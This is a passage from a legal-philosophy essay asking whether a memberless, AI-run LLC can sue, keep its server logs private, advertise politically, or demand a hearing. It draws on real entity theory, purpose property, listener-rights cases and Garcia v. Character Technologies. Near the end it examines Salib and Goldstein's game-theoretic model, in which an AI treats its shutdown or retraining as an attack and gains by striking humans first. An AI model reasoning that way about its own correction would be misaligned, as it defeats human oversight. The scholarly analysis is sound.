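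## Testing the claim under the real entity theory

Under the real entity theory, the right belongs to the organisation itself, so a judge does not have to look for members. The judge has to decide whether the test company is the kind of organisation the theory describes. It almost certainly is not under the theory's original version, but it may be under the version philosophers now defend.

### From German guilds to American companies

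The German legal historian Otto von Gierke developed the theory in the late nineteenth century, largely in opposition to Savigny's view that a company is a fiction. Gierke had studied the guilds, villages and towns of medieval Germany, and thought they had purposes and a common will before any ruler approved them. In his view a group's officers are its organs, so when the master of a guild signs a lease, the guild itself acts, much as a person acts with a hand. Gierke also relied on the experience of members, since people who belong to a church or a nation often feel that it is a whole that includes them and will outlast them.

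Frederic Maitland, an English legal historian, translated part of Gierke's work in 1900. In his introduction he described the German fellowship as "a living organism and a real person". For his own, more practical argument, he imagined a country called Nusquamia that owes you money, and asked which human beings owe it. Listing its present officials or taxpayers doesn't answer the question, because the debt will outlast them all. Maitland thought that people ordinarily treat organised groups as units with rights and duties, and that a lawyer who refuses to do so misdescribes the facts. The lamp supplier's debt raises the same puzzle about the creditor, because after the founder leaves, nobody can name a human being to whom the supplier owes the money.

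Ernst Freund, an American lawyer with German training, published *The Legal Nature of Corporations* in 1897. Tretyakov (2016), in *Corporate Identity and Group Dignity*, credits Freund with a version of the theory in which people who form a group check and balance one another's wishes. This produces a new choice that differs from what any of them would have chosen alone and from the sum of their separate choices.

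According to *Ernst Freund as Precursor of the Rational Study of Corporate Law*, Freund also argued that the corporate form protects a company's property both from insiders who defect and from outsiders. If Peter leaves the bakery, he cannot take an oven with him, and a bank collecting on his car loan cannot seize one. The test company has no insiders left, but it still needs protection from the founder's creditors, who might otherwise seize its lamps.

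American lawyers took up the real entity theory around 1900. In his influential *Santa Clara Revisited*, the legal historian Morton Horwitz (1986) argues that the *Santa Clara* decision of 1886 did not rest on the theory, and that it spread in the following decades because it suited large companies. If the state had created a company, the state had a special reason to control it. If a company was a partnership of its shareholders, it was hard to justify letting a majority force a merger on a dissenter, since partners normally have to agree to such a change. Describing the company as a being with its own will removed both difficulties. Horwitz treats this history as evidence against Dewey's claim that such theories can serve any side.

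Judges seldom relied on the theory alone, and it did not always help companies. In *Hale v. Henkel* the Supreme Court used it to deny a company the privilege against self-incrimination. The Court came closer to Gierke in *United Mine Workers v. Coronado Coal* (1922), which allowed a lawsuit against an unincorporated union. Chief Justice Taft described the union as plainly acting as a unit, with hundreds of thousands of members, its own officers and a large strike fund. But he also pointed to statutes that already recognised unions.

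Chesterman finds that theorists and sociologists favour the theory more than legislators and judges do. Banteka's finding that judges hardly mention autonomy fits this.

### A verdict that most of the judges reject

The best-known modern version of the theory, by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, does not rely on living organisms. It draws on a puzzle about courts that Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call the doctrinal paradox. Suppose three judges hear the test company's claim against the lamp supplier. The supplier is liable only if there was a valid contract and the supplier broke it.

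| | Was there a contract? | Did the supplier break it? | Is the supplier liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the three majority answers contradict one another. If the court counts only the votes on liability, the supplier wins. If it settles the first two questions by majority and then decides liability from those answers, the supplier loses, although two of the three judges think the supplier should win.

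If the court must decide three questions instead of two, it can reach a verdict that every judge rejects. Suppose the shop must also prove that it suffered a loss, and each of the three judges answers no to a different question. Each judge would then find the supplier not liable. But each question gets two yes votes, so a court that votes question by question holds the supplier liable.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem goes well beyond courts. Suppose a group wants a voting rule that does three things:

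- It works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles every question in the same way, looking only at the votes on that question.

No such rule can guarantee that the group's answers to connected questions will be complete and consistent. A group that wants consistent answers usually has to give up the last condition and let some of its answers follow from others. The group can then be committed to a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group is an agent in its own right, because nobody can work out its view on each question from its members' views on that question alone.

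Two points weaken the example as evidence. Judges normally vote on the outcome and publish their reasons separately, so a real court need not adopt a single set of views on all three questions. Some philosophers also object that members of a group can vote tactically. If Judge 1 knows that the court will decide question by question, Judge 1 can vote that there was no contract, despite believing that there was one, and the supplier will not be held liable. Judge 1's tactical vote, rather than the court's own view of the contract, would then explain the verdict.

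The example matters less for a memberless company, where no member's opinion competes with the company's. List accepts that he has no comparable theorem for AI systems but does not think he needs one. A group's views depend on what its members think, so someone has to show that they are not just the members' views. People only create an AI system and influence what it does, so the same doubt does not arise.

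### Three conditions for an agent

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an agent. It must have states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. List's example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it.

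The test company seems to meet all three conditions. Its records show that it paid for 2,000 lamps and received none. It aims to sell goods at a profit, and it pursues this by suing the supplier, finding another one and changing its prices. A simpler company might not qualify. List thinks some weaker systems are better seen as advanced tools, and the automated cloud storage broker in Bayern's example could be one of them.

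List's argument that organisations really are agents starts from social science. Economists explain what a firm does by what it wants and believes, and no other approach explains it nearly as well. If our best explanations of a thing have to treat it as an agent, List argues, we have a provisional reason to think it is one. The pedestrians on a street fail this test, because nobody explains anything by what they collectively want. The test company does rather well. Knowing what it has too much of and what its rivals charge would help someone predict its next price cut much more than knowing about the founder's personality or the chips its software runs on.

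However, the conditions are not very demanding, and even a fox meets them. For an agent to be held responsible, List also requires that it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, can act on that judgement, and has adequate information and control over what it does. A company can meet this standard through compliance departments and ethics committees. List borrows Pettit's word "conversable" for such an agent, meaning that others can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back.

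In 2021 List thought that AI systems did not yet qualify. AI systems can now discuss the fairness of a refund at length, so a judge would learn more from whether such discussions change what the shop does than from the discussions themselves.

### A human association or an organised way of deciding

Whether the theory covers the test company depends on what made a group real in the first place.

List thinks a group is real because of how its decisions are organised. In his view, agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware", and a company is in effect an AI system made of people. A firm that replaces its managers with software has changed its hardware, as a person does when they have a knee replaced. On this reading, a company with no people in it can be as real as Joan and Peter's bakery.

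Gierke thought the people in an association were essential. He called his 1902 lecture on the subject *The Nature of Human Associations*, and he appealed to a feeling of belonging that only a member can have. Freund's version, as Tretyakov presents it, also requires people, because a new will emerges when they combine their own, and the test company has no human wills to combine.

Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), which brought the idea back into philosophy, gives some support to both readings. French located a company's agency in its internal decision structure, meaning its chart of who answers to whom and its rules about what counts as a company decision. Software can follow rules like these, but French described the structure as a way of combining the intentions and acts of human beings.

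A few recent writers on AI assume the human reading. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard example of a collective, legal, non-human agent. It says the law ascribes agency to the entity itself and not merely to the people who compose it. This allows for a separate agent but assumes that the agent is composed of people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) accepts that the law treats corporations as separate persons but adds that responsibility for what they do ultimately leads back to identifiable humans.

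List himself draws a distinction that weakens the test company's case. In a footnote he writes that group agents "coalesce out of human agents", whereas people typically just design AI agents and put them into operation. By this account the test company is an AI agent with a company's legal form, not a group agent. The shop's lawyer can still argue that it is an agent, but the argument has to rest on what the AI system can do, not simply on a century of writing about guilds, unions and firms.

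Historically, the human reading is clearly better, and American courts have applied the theory only to organisations with people in them. This does not settle the matter, since Gierke had no reason to ask whether a guild could exist without its members. But a judge who applied the theory to the test company would be extending it.

### The company, the model or one running copy

If there is an agent in the shop, it could be the company, the AI model that runs it, or one of the copies of the model running at a given moment. The choice matters because a right must have a specific holder.

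A running copy is the least plausible holder of rights, because the shop may start a new copy for every customer and stop it when the conversation ends. A copy that exists for four minutes cannot sensibly own lamps or be a party to a lawsuit that takes two years.

The model lasts longer, but thousands of other businesses may use the same one. The lamp supplier could be among them, and if the model were the agent, the same agent would then be on both sides of the lawsuit. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) add in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that a single instance may use computers in several cities or countries, and that developers often update models. It is unclear whether an update resembles a person learning something or one individual replacing another.

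The company is the best candidate because its name, bank account, contracts and records stay the same when the software changes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this continuity in proposing an "Algorithmic Corporation", which treats a changing collection of AI systems as one legal actor. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and rejected it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts.

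But choosing the company raises a problem about its independence. When a human company loses a manager, the remaining colleagues carry on its habits and train the successor. If the test company's AI provider replaces the model, an outsider has changed every decision-maker in the shop at once. The shop's records and written aims provide some continuity, but whether that is enough depends on how much they constrain the new model. The model is hardly constrained under an operating agreement that only requires the company to do whatever the software decides.

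### Personhood for the AI system itself

Some writers would avoid these difficulties by making the AI system a legal person. Rhee (2025) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that the law could grant personhood to a future AI with self-awareness, agency and a distinct intelligence, and let it manage firms. Rhee thinks this worthwhile only if an AI creates more value as a manager than as a tool.

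Rhee would confine AI managers to private firms that are not corporations. US law already requires a corporation's directors to be human but lets nonhuman legal persons manage firms such as LLCs. Corporations also tend to be larger, so an AI's mistakes could do more damage to outsiders. The test company is an LLC, so Rhee's compromise would cover it. Rhee also lists "member" among the roles an AI person could fill. A shop with an AI member would no longer be memberless, and under the aggregate theory its lawyer could then ask about that member's rights.

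Alexander and colleagues compare three ways to treat future advanced AI systems: as objects, through "fictional" persons like companies, or as "non-fictional" persons like human beings. Non-fictional personhood would come with a legal identity, the official recognition that a birth certificate gives a child. They judge each option by how well it would keep the law consistent, without assuming that AI systems have feelings. They think today's systems should remain objects, but they tentatively prefer non-fictional personhood for some future systems that closely resemble humans, because people may want to marry such systems, leave them money or free them from their owners.

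They think the company form would fail such systems for three main reasons:

1. **A company and the system behind it are different things.** Grandpa is not identical to his art supply business, and a court can dissolve the business without dissolving Grandpa. An AI system whose company held every right would itself remain an object.
2. **The state can take a company's rights away.** A court can look through a company or close it, whereas a human being's right not to be a slave is permanent.
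3. **Companies lack some of the rights that matter most to a person.** They cannot vote, and they have no right to liberty.

These are good reasons not to treat incorporation as a step towards human rights for a machine. They are less of an obstacle to the test company, which is claiming the price of some lamps, not a human right such as marriage. Another part of the argument is a greater threat to its claim. Alexander and colleagues describe a fictional person as a bundle of rights and duties among existing people, and think it must ultimately involve such people. If they are right, the memberless shop is a problem because its rights and duties do not connect any existing people.

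They also think the law creates companies but recognises human beings, and would someday recognise some machines. Gierke would have rejected this division because he thought the law recognised companies too. A judge who accepts it can believe that an AI system is a real agent and still deny that the LLC it controls is one.

#### Whether an AI lacks something essential

The objection that a machine lacks some essential quality is older than any of these proposals. Lawrence Solum answered it in a 1992 law review article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, in which he imagines one AI applying to serve as a trustee and another claiming constitutional rights. He considers several candidates for the missing quality, including a soul, consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about something), feelings and free will.

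Solum replies that an argument from souls depends on religious premises that a court in a diverse society should not impose. He argues that we cannot observe consciousness directly in other people, so we infer it from how they behave and how they are made. If an AI behaved in the right way, and if scientists found that the processes behind its behaviour were similar enough to those of a human mind, we would have good reason to infer that it is conscious too. He also points out that human choices have causes, and argues that free will depends on whether those causes work through the agent's own reasoning.

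*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that consciousness cannot be a requirement for legal agency, because corporations, trusts and states have legal agency without it. This fully answers the consciousness objection when a lamp shop run by software only needs to enforce a contract, but not when a right exists because someone can suffer or believe. Solum's replies go further, but they show only that an AI need not lack anything essential. A court would still have to find out whether the software that runs the shop has the quality in question.

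### From being an agent to having rights

Even if the test company is an agent, its lawyer still has to explain why an agent should have rights. Many critics think this step fails, and agency and legal rights do not always occur together. The fox is an agent with no legal rights. A newborn baby has full legal personality before it can plan, and a dormant company that has never made a decision can still own a field. Foreign nationals living in the United States are clearly agents with political opinions, yet the Supreme Court has let the government ban their election spending.

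List accepts most of this. He separates rights that rest on a being's own importance from "derivative" rights, which rest on some other benefit. A university, for example, may own buildings and employ staff because society wants what universities do, whether or not anyone believes the university matters for its own sake. List would allow companies and AI systems only derivative rights, and only where these serve beings that matter in themselves, such as humans. He cites a passage in which Solum similarly suggests that free speech for AI systems would be easy to justify if it had the best consequences for humans. But this argument no longer depends on the real entity theory, because a judge could ask whether granting rights would benefit humans even if the entity were not an agent.

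Tretyakov offers a stronger link between agency and rights in group dignity, by which he means respect for a group's independent will as it pursues its basic goods. He does not think that convenience can explain everything about personhood. No legislature could save money on elderly care by declaring that people stop being persons at seventy. This is a good argument about human beings, but it carries over to organisations only if they matter in a similar way, which the critics deny. Tretyakov also warns against moving directly from a philosophical account of personhood to a list of legal rights.

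The idea of group dignity makes most sense where there is a group of people. If the state dissolves a congregation or a union, its members lose something they had together, even if each keeps every individual right. Gierke's version of the theory gives a powerful reason to protect that kind of shared life, but the test company has no such life. List's version can include the test company because it can form plans and carry them out, but that ability alone is a poor reason to limit what the state may do.

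### The four claims

The shop should win its claim over the lamps, and the real entity theory naturally explains why. The organisation noticed that its stock was low, chose a supplier and paid, so Maitland would say that the supplier owes its debt to the organisation. But Delaware's statute already lets the LLC sue, so the claim succeeds even if the judge doesn't consider the shop an agent.

**The server logs.** The shop should keep the limited protection that *Hale* gives every company, and the real entity theory adds nothing to it. List's reading does give some weight to the idea that a real agent needs somewhere private to think, and the logs may contain the closest thing the shop has to private thoughts. If the police could read every step of the shop's reasoning, they would learn far more than they could from a human company's minutes. The theory might even reopen the question of self-incrimination,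 since courts could no longer say so easily that a company has no mind to put under pressure. But the privilege exists to spare human beings that pressure, and nothing in List's three conditions implies that the shop would suffer under it.

The theory could help the shop most with the advertisement, because the shop can claim an opinion of its own, even if no member shares it. A delivery tax would reduce its sales, as its software has calculated, and it wants to persuade voters. But the shop's lawyer would need a judge to accept List's reading over Gierke's, to find that the company and not the model is the speaker, and to hold that having an opinion is enough for a right to campaign. The treatment of foreign nationals shows that the last step is doubtful even for human beings. The ban should therefore survive if the shop relies on this theory alone.

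A hearing is only useful to someone who can answer an accusation, and the test company may be able to. If officials believe it sold stolen goods, it can produce invoices and explain why it trusted the seller, which is roughly what Pettit means by being conversable. This is a sensible reason to admit the system's explanations into the record through a lawyer. But the right to the hearing still comes from the shop's property, as it does for a company that has no explanation to offer.

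The theory would not give the shop a right to survive the hearing. In Gierke's view, a state that cancels a guild's registration has not abolished the guild, because the members can still meet. The shop has no members who could carry it on, and its AI system could not own the lamps without the company.

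## Testing the claim on grounds of purpose, audience and consequences

Even if a court finds no members behind the test company and doubts that the company is itself an agent, it can ask what the company's property is for, who would hear its speech, and what would happen if the law refused its claims. None of these questions depends on what a company really is.

### Property that belongs to a purpose

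The nineteenth-century German jurist Alois von Brinz thought lawyers were wrong to invent a person to own a foundation's property just because no human owned it. He held that property can belong either to somebody or to a purpose, and he called the second kind *Zweckvermögen*, or purpose property. Roman lawyers already knew of property without an owner, such as an inheritance that no heir had yet accepted. The test company is in much the same position during the 90 days in which it may find a new member.

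Brinz wanted to do without the invented person. Modern law keeps it because somebody has to sign contracts and appear in court, but some legal systems have accepted the rest of his idea. Germany's Civil Code now defines a foundation as a juristic person that has no members and holds assets for the lasting pursuit of a purpose its founder chose. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, owns the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott and uses their dividends to fund science.

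Indian law applies a similar idea to Hindu deities. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then India's final court of appeal, heard a Calcutta family's dispute over where to keep its household idol. It treated the idol as a legal person whose own wishes counted, and wanted a neutral representative to speak for it. In 1969 the Supreme Court of India held that a deity is an "individual" who can owe income tax, although American judges read the same word in the Patent Act as covering only human beings. The Indian court came close to Brinz in its 2019 judgment on Ayodhya, a site that Hindus and Muslims both claimed. It explained that the law gives personality to the worshippers' pious purpose, which the idol embodies. It ruled for the deity but refused to treat the land as a person too.

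New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the river's Māori tribes, or iwi. The river now owns the parts of its bed that the government used to own, and has a NZ$30 million fund for its care.

| Legal person | What its property is for | Who speaks for it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A German foundation | The purpose its founder chose | A board, under state supervision | Whoever the purpose serves, such as students or researchers |
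| A Hindu deity | Worship | A manager called a *shebait*, or a worshipper if the manager fails | The worshippers |
| The Whanganui River | The river's health and wellbeing | Two people, one nominated by the iwi and one by the government | The river, the iwi and others who depend on it |
| The test company | Selling goods at a profit | An AI system, through a lawyer | Creditors until the shop pays them, then nobody in particular |

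None of the first three has members, but each has humans who speak for it and humans who benefit. The Supreme Court of India has said that the true beneficiaries of a religious endowment are the worshippers, not the idol. Orts, who argues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog for giving forests, rivers and even some individual trees legal personality, also relies on human stewards to assert their rights in court.

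### Replacing the trustees with software

Suppose a foundation that pays school fees hands every decision to an AI system. The students still receive the money. Outsiders can still judge the decisions against the founder's instructions, and the state supervisor can still step in if the system misuses the money. But the foundation no longer has a person who has accepted a duty of loyalty to its purpose and whom a court can question, remove or order to repay money. Closer supervision can make up for part of that loss. Brinz's theory doesn't require the manager to be human, because in his view the manager never owned the property.

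An AI system might be more impartial than cousins who disagree about where an idol should live. If it neglected the temple, a worshipper could probably go to court, because in 1967 the Supreme Court of India let a worshipper sue for a deity whose manager had acted against it. An AI system would be a much worse substitute for the Whanganui River's two representatives, who matter partly because the iwi and the government each chose one after more than a century of dispute. It could measure the water quality better than either representative and still be unable to represent the iwi or the government.

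The test company has no human trustees, and it has a purpose only in the thin sense that it sells lamps to buy more lamps. Common-law judges have distrusted purposes that nobody can enforce since at least 1804, when an English court refused to uphold a gift to a bishop for whatever benevolent purposes he approved, because there was nobody in whose favour the court could order performance. Charities escape this objection because a public official, usually the attorney general, can enforce their purposes.

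The founder could have solved much of this before she left. If the operating agreement sent the profits to a town library and let the librarian sue for missed payments, the shop would be more like the companies that the Zeiss foundation owns. Without those terms, purpose theory provides a weaker basis for the shop's rights than for a foundation's.

It does explain the lamp claim. The shop paid, say, about $40,000 out of a fund for its trade, and the fund's lack of a human owner does not give the supplier a better right to that money.

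Purpose theory also supports the hearing, partly because the state may receive the shop's money if it closes. When a German foundation closes and its constitution names nobody to receive the assets, they go to the state. An American state may likewise receive the shop's bank balance if nobody is entitled to it. Officials who want to close the shop may therefore be acting for a treasury that would gain, which is a good reason to let somebody neutral check whether the shop has really lost its last member.

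Brinz's theory gives the shop little basis for keeping police out of its server logs. A foundation that runs a clinic could argue that its purpose would fail if police were free to read patients' files, but people would keep buying lamps if police could read the shop's logs. The advertisement against a delivery tax does serve the shop's trade, so it falls within the shop's purpose, but that shows only that the shop may campaign if no law forbids it. Brinz was writing about who holds property, and his theory gives no reason why a legislature could not forbid the campaign.

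### What the audience is entitled to hear

In *Bellotti* (1978), Justice Powell of the US Supreme Court asked whether the law restricted expression that the First Amendment exists to protect. He thought the Massachusetts court had been wrong to ask instead whether companies have free speech rights, which it found they do only when an issue materially affects their business or property. Debate about a proposed tax clearly was such expression, and he wrote that its value in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". On this reasoning, a ban on the shop's advertisement may be invalid because of what voters would lose, even if the shop has no members and no will or rights of its own.

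Christian Dobson Santiago traces the same idea through other cases in *The Listener's First Amendment*. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, relying heavily on the value of price information to consumers. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is closer to the test company's situation. A federal statute made people ask for foreign "communist political propaganda" before the post office would deliver it. Justice Brennan, concurring, noted that the senders were foreign governments whose own constitutional claims were doubtful, but this didn't matter because the recipients were asserting their own rights.

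*Lamont* suggests that a voter could challenge the ban on the shop's advertising without the shop being a party, but she would have to show a specific connection to the shop. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Court refused to let people sue merely because they wanted to hear what others might say online, and required a concrete connection to a particular speaker. A regular customer who had asked the shop how the tax would affect her orders would have a better case than a passer-by. The shop could instead assert the voters' rights itself, an approach a chatbot company tried in Florida in 2025.

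### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbots' output was speech and that users had a right to receive it.

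In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted one of Character Technologies' arguments, that it could rely on its users' right to receive speech. People normally cannot assert somebody else's rights in court unless they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders the person from suing, but judges relax this rule for sellers. Conway compared the company to an Oklahoma beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women.

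Conway then held that the company had not shown there was any speech to receive. It had compared its chatbots to video game characters and social media posts without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that produces text.) She relied on a question Justice Barrett had raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If a platform tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides what is hateful, has any human being with First Amendment rights made an expressive choice? Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and let most of the case continue. A footnote adds that the chatbot itself is not a person under the Bill of Rights, citing a 1983 decision about a man who exhibited a talking cat.

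Both sides were unhappy with part of the ruling's reasoning. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, Garcia had argued that a listener's right derives from a human speaker and that no human claimed these words. Law professor Eric Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that some courts are less receptive to the right to receive speech, and wondered what role the company was claiming if it was neither the listener nor the publisher. FIRE, a free speech organisation, filed a brief urging an immediate appeal.

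No appeal court ruled on the question. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the settlement covered several similar suits. The argument has since come up in a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

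Commentators have mostly gone further than Conway. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, relies on Americans' right to encounter ideas whatever their source and on the AI developer's right to editorial control over training data and guardrails. Only the first right helps the test company, because the firm that trained its AI model never decided to oppose a delivery tax.

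### Whether voters' interests protect the advertisement

Dobson Santiago would replace Conway's question of who made an expressive choice with the easier question of whether the words that reached the reader carried meaning. To stop companies from using their customers' rights to escape every safety rule, he would have the First Amendment cover the ideas and information a system communicates, but not the way somebody built it. He concedes that this line is hard to draw for a companion chatbot, whose defect may be what it says to a lonely teenager.

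The line is much easier to draw for the shop. If its advertisement claims that the tax would add $4 to every delivery, voters can check the figure and believe or dismiss it, whoever wrote it. A ban on that advertisement would target an argument rather than a defective product. The shop also has a stronger case than Character Technologies because *Bellotti* concerned political argument.

But *Lamont* doesn't settle the matter, because human beings wrote the pamphlets, even if the governments that sent them had no constitutional rights. A judge who agrees with Garcia could treat human authorship as an unstated assumption of the older cases.

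The audience's interest can also lose to other interests. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist lecture in person. The Supreme Court accepted that they had a First Amendment interest but still let the government refuse him a visa. The ban on election spending by foreign nationals doesn't fit a pure listener theory either, since voters lose as much information when the law silences a Canadian living in Ohio as when it silences a citizen. The state can argue that AI-run companies, like foreign nationals, are outside the community that governs itself through elections.

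The state would do better to bring evidence. Powell said in *Bellotti* that he would have considered proof that corporate advocacy threatened to undermine democratic processes, but Massachusetts had none. A state might show that a few AI-run companies had published thousands of advertisements under different names in the last week of a campaign. Voters could reasonably say that this left them worse informed. Even then, a rule requiring each advertisement to disclose that an AI-run company paid for it would solve much of the problem, and *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules. On this ground the shop should probably defeat a complete ban, but it should have to label its advertisements.

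An audience's interests don't support a claim to recover the price of 2,000 lamps. They would matter to the hearing only if officials were closing the shop because of its advertisements. They could matter to the search, but not if the shop sells lamps. In 2002 Colorado's highest court stopped police from getting a bookshop's sales record for a customer, partly because people may stop buying controversial books if the police can find out what they buy. If the test company sold books, it could make the same argument for its readers, and the judge would have no reason to ask who owned it.

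### Judging rights by their effects

Dewey thought that "person" means whatever the law makes it mean, and he recommended defining a legal person by what follows from calling something one. On this view, a court that enforces the lamp contract makes the shop a person to that extent, but the ruling does not settle whether the shop has rights against searches or a right to free speech.

Dewey put a practical limit on what a legislature may call a person. He observed that molecules and trees affect society but would behave the same way whether or not the law gave them rights. Companies, however, change what they do when they can sue or be sued. Chesterman and others ask whether an AI system deserves to be a person, whereas Dewey would ask whether making it one changes anybody's conduct. It clearly would for the test company. If courts refused to enforce its contracts, its software could respond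 by paying suppliers only after delivery, or by no longer dealing with small suppliers who cannot wait for their money.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask how to prevent a violent conflict between humans and AI systems that are roughly as capable as people but have different goals. The law now treats an AI system as property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it, and will want to if its goals are wrong. This gives the system a reason to resist and humans a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a two-player game in which an "attack" is an attempt to disable the other side permanently. For humans, an attack includes shutting the system down or retraining it.

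| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It therefore does better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true of humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by holding back. Threatening to punish the AI system does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

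A right not to be deleted could prevent conflict between humans and an AI system, but only under some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein model the right as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to a system that obeys them. The system then gets 1,500 from obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting, and humans still get 3,500 from exploiting it. If exploiting the system were worth 3,999 to humans before the transfer instead of 5,000, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop it fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would also always be tempted to withdraw the right, because whatever it gives the system comes out of their share.

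### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongful harm, which companies already have. A contract can make both sides better off. In their example, a seller and a buyer each have 1 unit of value if they don't trade and 3 if they do. Each would be tempted to take the other's half of the bargain and give nothing in return, but courts make cheating unprofitable. An AI system might sell humans a vaccine design in return for computing time that it could use as it liked.

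One exchange worth 3 is no match for a successful attack worth 5,000. But an attack ends the game, whereas trade can continue, and after 1,667 exchanges each side has more than 5,000. The payoffs become:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The result is weaker than Salib and Goldstein suggest when they describe cooperation as overcoming the dilemma. Cooperation becomes the best outcome for both sides, but a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but not certain, and each side still has to trust the other.

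The model also leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting future trades would generally just mean more trades were needed. That holds only if the discount is tiny, because when each trade counts for a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to a finite total. With their numbers, the total passes 5,000 only when the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. They rightly call the numbers schematic, but a system that expected humans to replace it next year would have little reason to wait.

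Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from trade between human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Both findings concern humans of broadly similar abilities, but the two argue that trade could continue without that similarity, because an AI system better than people at everything might still pay them for some tasks and save its own time for more valuable ones.

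In the test company, the LLC, rather than its AI system, holds all three rights. In practice the AI system can spend what the shop earns, which is the incentive Salib and Goldstein want. But whoever owns the model can still delete or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein count either as an attack, so the danger they describe would remain.

Their argument clearly supports enforcing the lamp contract. They add that the right to enforce contracts requires due process, at least in lawsuits over contracts, property and wrongful harm. Only a small extension of that argument would be needed to require a hearing before the state takes the shop's bank balance. Their core rights do not include privacy from the police or political speech.

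A judge could reach similar results by weighing consequences, without imagining a war. If suppliers could safely cheat AI-run companies, the shop's creditors and customers would bear the loss. A hearing is a small burden and may prevent a mistake. A warrant for the logs would protect the customers' addresses but cause some delay, so there is a fair case for requiring one when nothing is urgent. The effects of the advertisement are much less certain, and a court relying on consequences alone would have good reason to leave that decision to the legislature.

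### Objections to rights that depend on their effects

A right that exists because it is useful can disappear when it stops being useful. If AI-run shops turned out to drive up prices, the case for enforcing their contracts would weaken, and the shops could not claim that anyone had wronged them. Companies already face a similar risk, since Delaware can amend its LLC statute. But the problem is more serious for Salib and Goldstein, whose proposal works only if AI systems believe that humans will keep their word. They answer that humans will profit from keeping it. This is reasonable as long as humans do profit, but it gives both sides a reason to watch for signs that they will stop profiting.

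Rights for AI-controlled entities also serve people other than the holder. If these rights rest on the interests of the audience, an AI-run shop may advertise because voters want to hear from it, and it has no complaint of its own if nobody is listening. This seems a serious objection only if the AI system itself matters morally, since people do not think less of a foundation's rights for existing to benefit its students.

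The most direct objection is that the rights may hurt people. In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against making AI systems legal persons. They accept that the law could do this and could grant some rights without others. But they think a legal system should put human beings first when human moral rights conflict with those of other entities, and they expect AI persons to cause such conflicts. People could use an AI person to avoid liability, and an AI person that violated somebody's rights might be impossible to hold to account.

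That year, the European Parliament had raised the possibility of treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. Chesterman, citing Bryson and her co-authors, calls such responsibility an empty formality if the electronic person owns nothing. The test company does own something, but only what is in its account.

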